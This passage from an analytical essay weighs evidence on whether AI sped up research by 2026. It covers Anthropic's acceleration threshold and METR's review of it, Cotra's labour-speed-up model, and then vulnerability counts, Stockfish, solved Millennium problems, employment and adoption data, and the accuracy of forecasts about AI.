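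### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR's comparison uses the average rate over the baseline period, while the first condition uses the fastest sustained rate. The recent AECI trend is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, so METR's 1.9 implies an earlier average of about 15. A rate of 29 is a doubling only if the fastest earlier rate was 14.5 or lower, slightly below that average. On the central estimate, Anthropic was therefore just short of the threshold in October, and further short if its earlier progress included a faster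 stretch. However, the uncertainty in METR's estimate is many times larger than this gap, and the policy also counts progress that the company only expects.

Anthropic's statements moved towards the threshold during the autumn. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up research considerably, but put the speed-up at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models could plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold already, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe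 from them was low. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the condition for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Cotra also argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, as if they had ten days to work for every day that passes. That would be worth more than a staff ten times as large. Her argument has four steps.

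1. Capabilities depend on effective compute, which grows through both computation and better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must have more than doubled for the total to double. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.
2. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and the computing power they have for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour must rise by the square of the gain, or 4 to 9 times.
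3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. To keep the new pace, AI's help must therefore keep growing, and Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times.
4. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to that.

The first step depends on how much of the earlier growth came from algorithms. If algorithms supplied 60% on a logarithmic scale and computation the other 40%, then doubling the total requires algorithms to contribute 160% of the earlier total, or 2.7 times as much as before. If algorithms dominated, as Kaplan believes, the figure would be closer to 2.

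The second step uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to Lʷ × K¹⁻ʷ. L is labour, K is computing power for experiments and w is the weight of labour. Cotra sets w at 0.5, so multiplying the pace by x requires x² times as much labour. For any weight w, the exponent is 1/w. The table applies this to METR's range of estimates, assuming that AI caused 80% of each acceleration and that algorithms supplied 60% of the earlier growth.

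| Overall acceleration | Labour speed-up if w = 0.7 | If w = 0.5 | If w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 1.9 times | 3.1 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 2.9 times | 6.1 | 12 | 67 |

Estimates compatible with METR's report thus imply anything from almost no speed-up of researchers to an implausibly large one. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and the table shows that most of the uncertainty comes from squaring or cubing a poorly known number.

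The third step adds less, but it is harder to check. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company used to need 50% more labour each year because ideas were getting harder to find, and met that need by hiring. To progress twice as fast, it would need 2.25 times as much labour each year as the year before. If hiring still multiplied labour by 1.5, AI would have to provide another factor of 1.5 every year. After one year, Cotra's 4 to 9 times would become 6 to 13.5 times, with 10 near the middle. The adjustment would be smaller if AI drove less of the acceleration in late 2025, when METR thinks other causes probably contributed.

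Other researchers working on the same problem get lower figures. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, guesses that progress doubles when researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that a fourfold speed-up would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Both are close to the table's values for a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, so much of the disagreement with Cotra comes from the third step and from how much labour matters.

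The self-reports in the fourth step are weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people answer such questions inaccurately. For recorded output, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa infers from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good and as concise as before.

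A tenfold speed-up also requires AI to help with nearly everything researchers do. If coding is half their work and AI speeds up only the coding, their total output can at most double, however fast the coding becomes. A tenfold increase is possible only if no more than a tenth of the original work stays at its old speed. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. People and AI working closely together could still achieve a large speed-up, but this finding makes it harder to believe that AI is speeding up every activity.

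Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, accepts that AI has sped up research much more than he expected. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that METR's result, a doubling without faster growth in training computation, counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour is almost useless without more computation. The result doesn't test the moderate view he finds more plausible, that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. He adds that some of the best algorithms may only appear at larger scales of training, as happened with the Transformer, in which case faster researchers would still have to wait for more computing power.

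## Evidence outside AI tests: discoveries, jobs and adoption

Because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, outsiders checking for a speed-up have to look for its effects in public records. Many of these records, such as counts of security flaws, lists of unsolved problems and employment statistics, are older than language models. Nobody designed them to test AI, so developers find it harder to train for them. A company can train a model on problems like those in a benchmark, but it can't make the maintainers of other people's software accept its bug reports. For a similar reason, Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark".

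But these records often lag behind AI's abilities, and factors other than AI also affect what they measure. A firm may take years to reorganise its work around a new tool. If it hires fewer young programmers, the reason may be AI or higher interest rates.

### A surge in reported software flaws

METR's August 2026 study, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, plots all the public records of discoveries it could find and checks whether the slopes changed in January 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might exploit) rose sharply. Mathematical discoveries sped up somewhat, and records for faster algorithms showed no clear change. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

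The table shows vulnerabilities in four sets of software. The first two are cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. The fourth column is calculated as if reports continued at the same pace for the rest of the year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share marked as AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 42% |
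| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The rise extends beyond trivial flaws. cURL had 14 flaws rated above low severity in less than half of 2026, up from 2 in all of 2025. But only 3 of those 14 were marked as involving AI, so AI's visible contribution was mostly to the less serious reports. Its true contribution could be larger, because people don't always say how they found a flaw. Microsoft told customers to expect more fixes as AI helped defenders find more flaws, although hardly any of its reports mention AI.

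Epoch AI found a similar surge across 21 organisations. In June 2026, those organisations disclosed about 1,500 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview.

Attacks have not increased nearly as much. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by 10%, according to figures METR cites from the security company VulnCheck. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the number exploited may still catch up. But it may stay low if AI helps defenders fix flaws before anyone can use them.

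Part of the surge could come from a backlog of flaws that have built up in old software over decades. A much better search method will find many of them at once, and the count could then fall even while AI models continue to improve. A sharp rise in discoveries is therefore good evidence that AI has passed a useful threshold, but a poor measure of how fast it is improving.

### Flat records for faster algorithms

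METR's best evidence against a general acceleration is Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers improve. An outside tester plays each development version 20,000 times against the same old version on the same machine, so any gain comes from better software. Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of a speed-up. Volunteers credited a language model in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

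Progress was also slow in mixed-integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. The commercial program Gurobi became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025. Katja Grace's 2013 survey reported that some such algorithms roughly doubled in speed every year. All four releases came out before January 2026, so they can't show whether progress changed then.

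Other algorithm records change too rarely to be much help. Nobody has set a new record in the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia, since October 2023. Mathematicians also track an exponent that describes how the work of multiplying large grids of numbers grows with the size of the grids. It fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. A year without a new record would have been normal for either series before AI.

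METR calls the lack of a clear speed-up something of a puzzle. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple AI model had improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost. METR would have expected such methods to speed up progress more widely.

### Mathematics from August to December 2026

In August, METR counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year. They were the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems, and one problem and half of another from Ben Green's list of 100. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. It judged David Hilbert's 23 problems from 1900 and the seven Millennium Prize Problems from 2000 too sparse to use.

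A much bigger result followed in September, when OpenAI's AI system proved that a smoothly moving fluid can "blow up", or develop a singularity, in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations. This settled a Millennium problem, though Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result was controversial. Critics said the proof exploited a loophole, because an artificial outside force drives the fluid. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result without that force. *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) reports that the pair had not published a crucial computer calculation by the end of November.

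On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

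OpenAI also partly solved a third Millennium problem. It proved the existence of the Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force binding quarks together, but the other half of the problem, known as the mass gap, is still open. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture also remain open.

### Are the famous lists still too sparse?

Before September 2026, mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 26 years. The solutions to Navier–Stokes and Riemann bring the total to three, and both came after METR's breakpoint of January 2026. If solutions came at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least two of the three falling in the 11 months since the breakpoint would be about 1 in 280. METR chose the breakpoint before either result, so it did not pick the date to fit them.

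The list therefore now shows a break, but gives little indication of its size. Two solutions in 11 months are compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from about one every four years to nearly eight a year. Like AI tests, fixed lists of problems become less informative as more of the problems are solved, and this one has too few left to show much further acceleration.

Other famous lists provide little independent confirmation. The Riemann hypothesis is on Hilbert's, Smale's and Clay's lists, so an analyst who counted each list separately would count a proof of it three times.

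Someone might have proved the Riemann hypothesis around this time even without AI. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared drafts of a 900-page proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it, and readers have reported errors. If it is correct, the date of the Riemann proof is weaker evidence about AI. Without Riemann, the chance that at least one of the two remaining solutions would fall in the same 11 months is about 7%.

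A count of official prizes would still show no break, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a solution to be published and then accepted by mathematicians for at least two years. The number of prizes awarded will therefore stay at one until late 2028 at the earliest. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but the institute expects the proof to be hard to understand.

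### Hundreds of problems at once

A larger set of problems gives a better measure of the pace. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems after trying about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of them. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by the time of the analysis.

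We can convert this release into years of earlier progress, as AI Impacts did for other technologies. Mathematicians solved 13 of the 101 problems on Green's list from 2019 to 2025, or about 1.8% a year. At that rate, they would solve about 74 problems a year from a set of 4,000. OpenAI published 234 full solutions in a single day, equivalent to roughly three years of progress at the earlier rate.

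This comparison is rough, because Green's problems may be harder or easier than OpenAI's, and OpenAI chose which problems to try. But even if people normally solved the problems on OpenAI's list at three times the rate they solved Green's, the release would still contain a full year's progress.

The work was also moving fast. In October, OpenAI's model proved that a whole strip of the region where the Riemann hypothesis might have failed contains no exceptions. Nobody had excluded a whole strip before. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the hypothesis. The full proof followed about six weeks later.

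### Why progress differs between fields

METR suggests four reasons for the differences it found: spending, difficulty for AI, disclosure and data quality.

Spending probably explains part of the rise in vulnerabilities. In April, Anthropic announced it would donate up to $100 million in Mythos credits for finding and fixing them. Spending also helped with Navier–Stokes. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran up to 10,000 AI agents at once for about 88 hours, which cost millions of dollars.

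However, most of the October results were cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at $100 to $1,000. Even if each failed attempt had cost as much as a success, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Progress in mathematics therefore did not need a large budget to speed up.

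Differences in difficulty are harder to measure. One common explanation is that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. This fits mathematics and software flaws, but it doesn't explain the flat algorithm records, since a computer can also check whether a chess program has become stronger.

A better explanation may be that AI has more targets to choose from in mathematics. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it tried, which would be about 360 results from 4,000 problems. To speed up Stockfish, AI has to improve a single program on which skilled people have already tried many ideas. If AI had a 9% chance of causing a visible break in each of the seven algorithm series METR followed, the chance of seeing none would be about 50%. The flat records are therefore compatible with AI being as good at algorithms as it is at mathematics.

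These records also leave out some kinds of algorithmic progress. In October, OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Refuting it means that much faster algorithms exist for very large versions of the problem, at least in theory. Such a result would not appear in any of METR's seven series.

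Secrecy could also hide progress, especially in AI research. A company can keep a better training method to itself, whereas people usually have to disclose a vulnerability so that users can install a fix. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one important calculation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Anthropic also limits its public models' help with developing frontier AI, which may slow progress outside the company. But Stockfish is open to anyone, so secrecy doesn't explain its steady pace well.

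Poor data could hide an acceleration or create a false one. METR's rough count of solutions to problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős rose in 2024 and again in 2026. METR dated the solutions by the years of the papers cited on a website, whose maintainer warns against using it to measure pace. METR couldn't explain the 2024 rise and was unsure whether AI had contributed.

### More papers, but not more results per paper

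Most mathematicians work outside OpenAI and Anthropic, and their output had changed much less by mid-2026. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) analysed papers from arXiv, the main website for sharing research before journals publish it. The yearly number of AI papers had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other large fields showed little acceleration. Papers contained no more theorems, figures or tables than before.

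Brand also expected mathematicians to use AI to check their proofs before posting them. He had AI models review 4,800 proofs and found that errors had, if anything, become more common in 2025. Many of the mistakes should have been easy for AI to catch. The reviews may contain errors, but they suggest that many researchers were not yet using the available tools.

Authors who had published before 2020 put their names on more papers after ChatGPT came out. This increase disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so most of it came from larger teams.

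METR found that combinatorics submissions to the same site rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. Brand's yearly figures would hardly show such a recent rise. But more papers need not mean more discoveries, because AI also makes it easier to write weak papers.

The same gap between effort and results appears in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI greatly increased the amount of code programmers wrote, but raised the number of releases by only 30%.

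### Hanson's ratings of automation at work

If AI were changing ordinary work, it should affect which jobs are becoming more automated. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for this effect in the O*NET ratings that Hanson had described to AI Impacts. They used 1,505 expert reports on 832 kinds of US job from 1999 to 2019. *Economics Letters* later published a shorter version.

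In that interview, Hanson had already mentioned their findings that the predictors of automation hardly changed and that more automation did not mean fewer workers or lower pay. The average level of automation did not change either. Twenty-five ordinary job features explained more than half the variation in automation between jobs, and the best predictor was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of work.

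Jobs did gradually gain features that made them easier to automate, enough to raise the expected level of automation by about a third of a standard deviation. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson suggests this happened because nearby tasks had already been automated.

The flat average may be misleading because, as Hanson acknowledges in *Automation*, the experts' standards may have drifted. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed only moderately automated in 2019. If the experts judged each job against the technology of the time, average ratings could stay the same while automation increased greatly.

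In May 2025, Hanson added a note that five more years of data had not changed the results much. This is weak evidence about recent AI. The original data averaged about 75 reports a year, or fewer than two per job over 20 years. At the same pace, five more years would add about 375 reports. Only around 150 of them would come from after the release of ChatGPT, so most jobs would have no rating from that period.

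A future update could be more informative if it examined which job features predict automation. Language models have little direct effect on work whose pace depends on machinery, so if they were driving a new wave of automation, writing or programming should become a better predictor. Hanson told AI Impacts that continued tracking might reveal such a departure from trend. He added that the ratings measure AI's actual effects, so they would not show an extreme change before it happened.

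### Has the mix of occupations changed faster?

Economists can also compare how quickly the mix of occupations changes after different technologies arrive. A common measure is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |sᵢ,₁ − sᵢ,₀|

Here sᵢ,₀ and sᵢ,₁ are the shares of workers in occupation i at the start and end of the period. Suppose three occupations have 50%, 30% and 20% of workers, and two years later they have 45%, 32% and 23%. The changes are 5, 2 and 3 points, so D is 5%, the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the original mix.

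The Budget Lab at Yale used this measure in October 2025 to compare the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix of occupations had changed only about 1 percentage point more than in the internet period, and the change had sped up in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. By this measure, AI's effect on the job market was not unusually large at that point.

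Comparing AI with the internet era, however, could make AI's effect on jobs look unusual even if it is modest by the standards of the past century. The economists David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers studied the US job market since 1880 and found that the mix of occupations changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period they measured. Electricity and steam power had brought much larger changes, but over decades. The economists also saw signs that change had recently sped up, including a 25% fall in retail sales jobs over ten years, which they attributed mainly to online shopping.

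The index also misses changes within occupations. If every accountant starts using AI for half their work but the number of accountants stays the same, D does not change. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, found that most of the change in work between 2005 and 2015 happened within occupations. AI could likewise greatly change what people do at work long before it changes their job titles.

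### Young workers in exposed jobs

Studies of young workers have found clearer signs of a change. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll data to study employment in occupations whose tasks AI can do. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. By August 2026, the same researchers had found a gap of 19%.

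*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared college graduates by subject. For new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

These results are compatible with little change in the overall mix of occupations. Suppose that young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 1% of the workforce. If 16% of them moved to other occupations, the index D would rise by only 0.16 percentage points, even though the effect on those workers would be serious.

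The cause of the gap is still hard to establish. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before the gap appeared, and many technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that affect all of a firm's workers, but a downturn might still hit junior programmers harder than the firm's other workers. The evidence that AI caused the gap would be stronger if the gap kept growing after interest rates fell, or if it followed improvements in AI across several occupations.

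### Adoption compared with computers and the internet

Claims that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology are often based on ChatGPT's rapid growth. A fair comparison has to use the same kind of survey for each technology and count from a similar starting point. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming counted from the first mass-market product and asked US adults under 65 whether they used the technology.

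| Technology | Starting point | Time to survey | Used it at all | Used it at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 3 years | About 20% | About 25% of workers |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 2 years | About 20% | – |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | Just under 2 years | About 39% | About 28% of workers |

Overall, generative AI spread about twice as fast as the internet. At work, it spread about as fast as the personal computer, so the faster overall spread came mainly from use outside work.

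Part of that advantage was price. An IBM PC cost well over $1,000 in 1981, whereas most people could try ChatGPT free on a device they already owned. The comparison also depends on the starting date. If we count from GPT-3's release in 2020, generative AI took four years to reach 39%.

These surveys also count someone who tried AI once the same as someone who uses it all day. Bick and colleagues estimated that in late 2024 people used generative AI for only 1% to 5% of all working hours. Use at work has grown since. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* cites a survey that put it at 46% by mid-2025, but that survey asked a different question, so comparing it with the earlier 28% doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

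Revenue measures how much customers value using AI. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold per year.

The apparent acceleration in total AI revenue could happen even if no company's growth rate rose. Suppose one company has revenue of 90 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of the total. Todd describes a similar pattern, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. To tell whether overall AI revenue growth had really sped up, he proposed watching whether Anthropic kept its pace once it had most of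 the market.

### Where a break is visible

The table separates evidence of a break from how much each series could yet show.

| Series | Break visible? | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported software vulnerabilities | Yes, in 2026 | Partly more spending, perhaps a backlog |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | Slight rise | Attacks can lag by years |
| Solved mathematical problems | Yes, from autumn 2026 | Size of the break uncertain |
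| Stockfish's strength | No, up to August 2026 | One heavily optimised program |
| Mixed-integer programming | No, up to 2025 | Too early to show a change in 2026 |
| Automation ratings | No, up to about 2024 | Too few recent ratings |
| Mix of occupations | Little, up to 2025 | Misses changes within occupations |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Yes, since late 2022 | Other causes possible |
| Adoption | Faster overall, similar at work | Counts occasional use |
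| AI companies' revenue | Yes, up to early 2026 | Partly a shift between companies |

The clearest breaks from past trends are in fields where a single AI output can count as a discovery as soon as someone checks it. Employment takes longer to change because firms first have to reorganise their work, so we can learn little about the AI models of 2026 from the flat job statistics. The chess program Stockfish was also still improving at its old pace in August, but this is harder to explain by such a delay, because volunteers can submit an AI-written improvement at any time and tests would quickly show whether it worked.

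## Expert judgement and the record of forecasts

Few fields of AI have a record as precise as Stockfish's rating, so analysts also rely on human judgement. They ask researchers how fast their own fields have progressed, which gives a rough estimate of the past pace of progress. They also compare forecasts with results, which mainly measures how accurate the forecasters were. A result that surprises everyone shows that the forecasts were wrong, but progress may still have been no faster than in earlier years.

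### Twenty years of progress, according to researchers

In 2012 Hanson went to a conference on probability in AI, a subject he had worked on two decades earlier. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in those 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years, he put the same question to about 15 researchers he met. He asked about each field as people had understood it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field around whatever succeeded.

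A field that covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years needs another 20/f − 20 years to cover the rest at the same pace. The table applies this formula to some of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

| Subfield and respondent | Year | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (Boi Faltings) | 2013 | Already past human level | – | 0 |
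| Natural language processing (Claire Cardie) | 2013 | 20% | – | 80 |
| Language (Henry Kautz) | 2016 | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| Knowledge representation (Murray Shanahan) | 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell) | 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Early human vision (Timothy Meese) | 2014 | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar) | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |

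Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, and gets a date of 2392 from his survey.

AI researchers who are asked directly for a date usually give one 40 or 50 years away. Hanson told AI Impacts that he trusted his own question more because of construal-level theory, which says that people think about distant and abstract things using simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, someone may be sure of having a happy marriage one day but unsure whether their present relationship will survive the week. By contrast, a researcher who thinks back over 20 years in one speciality remembers the problems that nobody solved. Hanson also said the direct answers were inconsistent, because researchers put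 the date when most people would lose their jobs about twice as far off as the date when computers could do almost everything.

### A larger survey

AI Impacts put Hanson's question to a larger group in its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* AI Impacts received 111 answers and used 107 of them. The table shows how the implied wait varied with experience.

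| Time in the subfield | Responses | Median wait for human-level AI, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 years |

The overall figure of 36 years gives a date of 2056, the same as the median date from one of the survey's direct questions. So in this sample, asking about past progress did not produce a later date than asking for one directly. Hanson's much later date was probably due more to the people he chose than to the question he asked, although eight researchers with 20 years' experience are too few to prove this.

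One explanation is that most of the progress was recent, so newcomers had seen mainly the fast part. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. Four of the nine people who answered Hanson on this point also reported acceleration. Three of those four spoke to him in 2015 or 2016, and all three said the change had happened within the previous five years.

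However, the career question is weak evidence of acceleration because it doesn't specify a scale. Under steady exponential growth, the second half of a career always looks faster to researchers who judge progress by absolute gains. People may also join a field because its progress is already accelerating.

Still, a recent change of pace greatly changes the extrapolation. Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, with half of that progress in the last five. The rest would take 180 years at the 20-year average and 90 years at the recent pace. If the pace keeps doubling every five years, it would take about 16 years.

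At Cardie's rate, natural language processing would be only a third of the way to human level in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with language models that prove famous theorems. The 2392 date can't be checked yet, but the method clearly failed for language. Hanson had said the method would work only while the problems, tools and people stayed similar, and deep learning changed the tools just as he was collecting answers.

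The newest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, covers more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced its system's Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median estimate. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

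### Surprise without acceleration

A steady trend can surprise forecasters year after year. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old and new rates, which were about 6 and 14 points a year on the ECI. If progress stayed at 14 points a year, someone who expected 10 would have been 4 points too low after one year and 8 after two.

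Todd also made an arithmetical mistake. If a test score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as it did to rise from 2% to 4%, but he had tended to expect a rise from 10% to about 12% in that time. This error makes a steady trend look like an acceleration.

Progress can also be extremely fast and still closely match the median forecast. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2% when a survey of forecasters opened in late 2024, and it rose to 24% shortly afterwards. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

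### What the scored forecasts show

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened in AI.

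| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median specialist expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the forecasters didn't underestimate every technology.

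Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The institute has run regular surveys since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early ones. The next table compares some of the panel's forecasts with results, alongside those of 421 mostly junior AI professionals and enthusiasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

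| Metric and date | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
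| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, 2025 | 2025 survey | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Panel | 4% | 5.7% | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2026 | Panel experts | 14% | At least 33% a year early | Too slow |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Panel experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Too slow |

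The LiveCodeBench miss looks less dramatic given the size of the test set, which had only 15 hard problems according to a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set the new record of 33%, which the experts had not expected until 2030, by solving five of them. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

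The panel went wrong on time horizons by forecasting the old trend for a few months and then a sharp slowdown. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the time horizon started at 1.5 hours in late April, and the experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December. That means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original long-run rate and much slower than in recent years. They also expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight in three or four years would mean doubling only about every two and a half years.

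The 2025 survey's median forecast for revenue was about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' annualised revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The rest came from underestimating growth. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct starting figure, the high end of the growth rates many people used, would have given only $19.2 billion.

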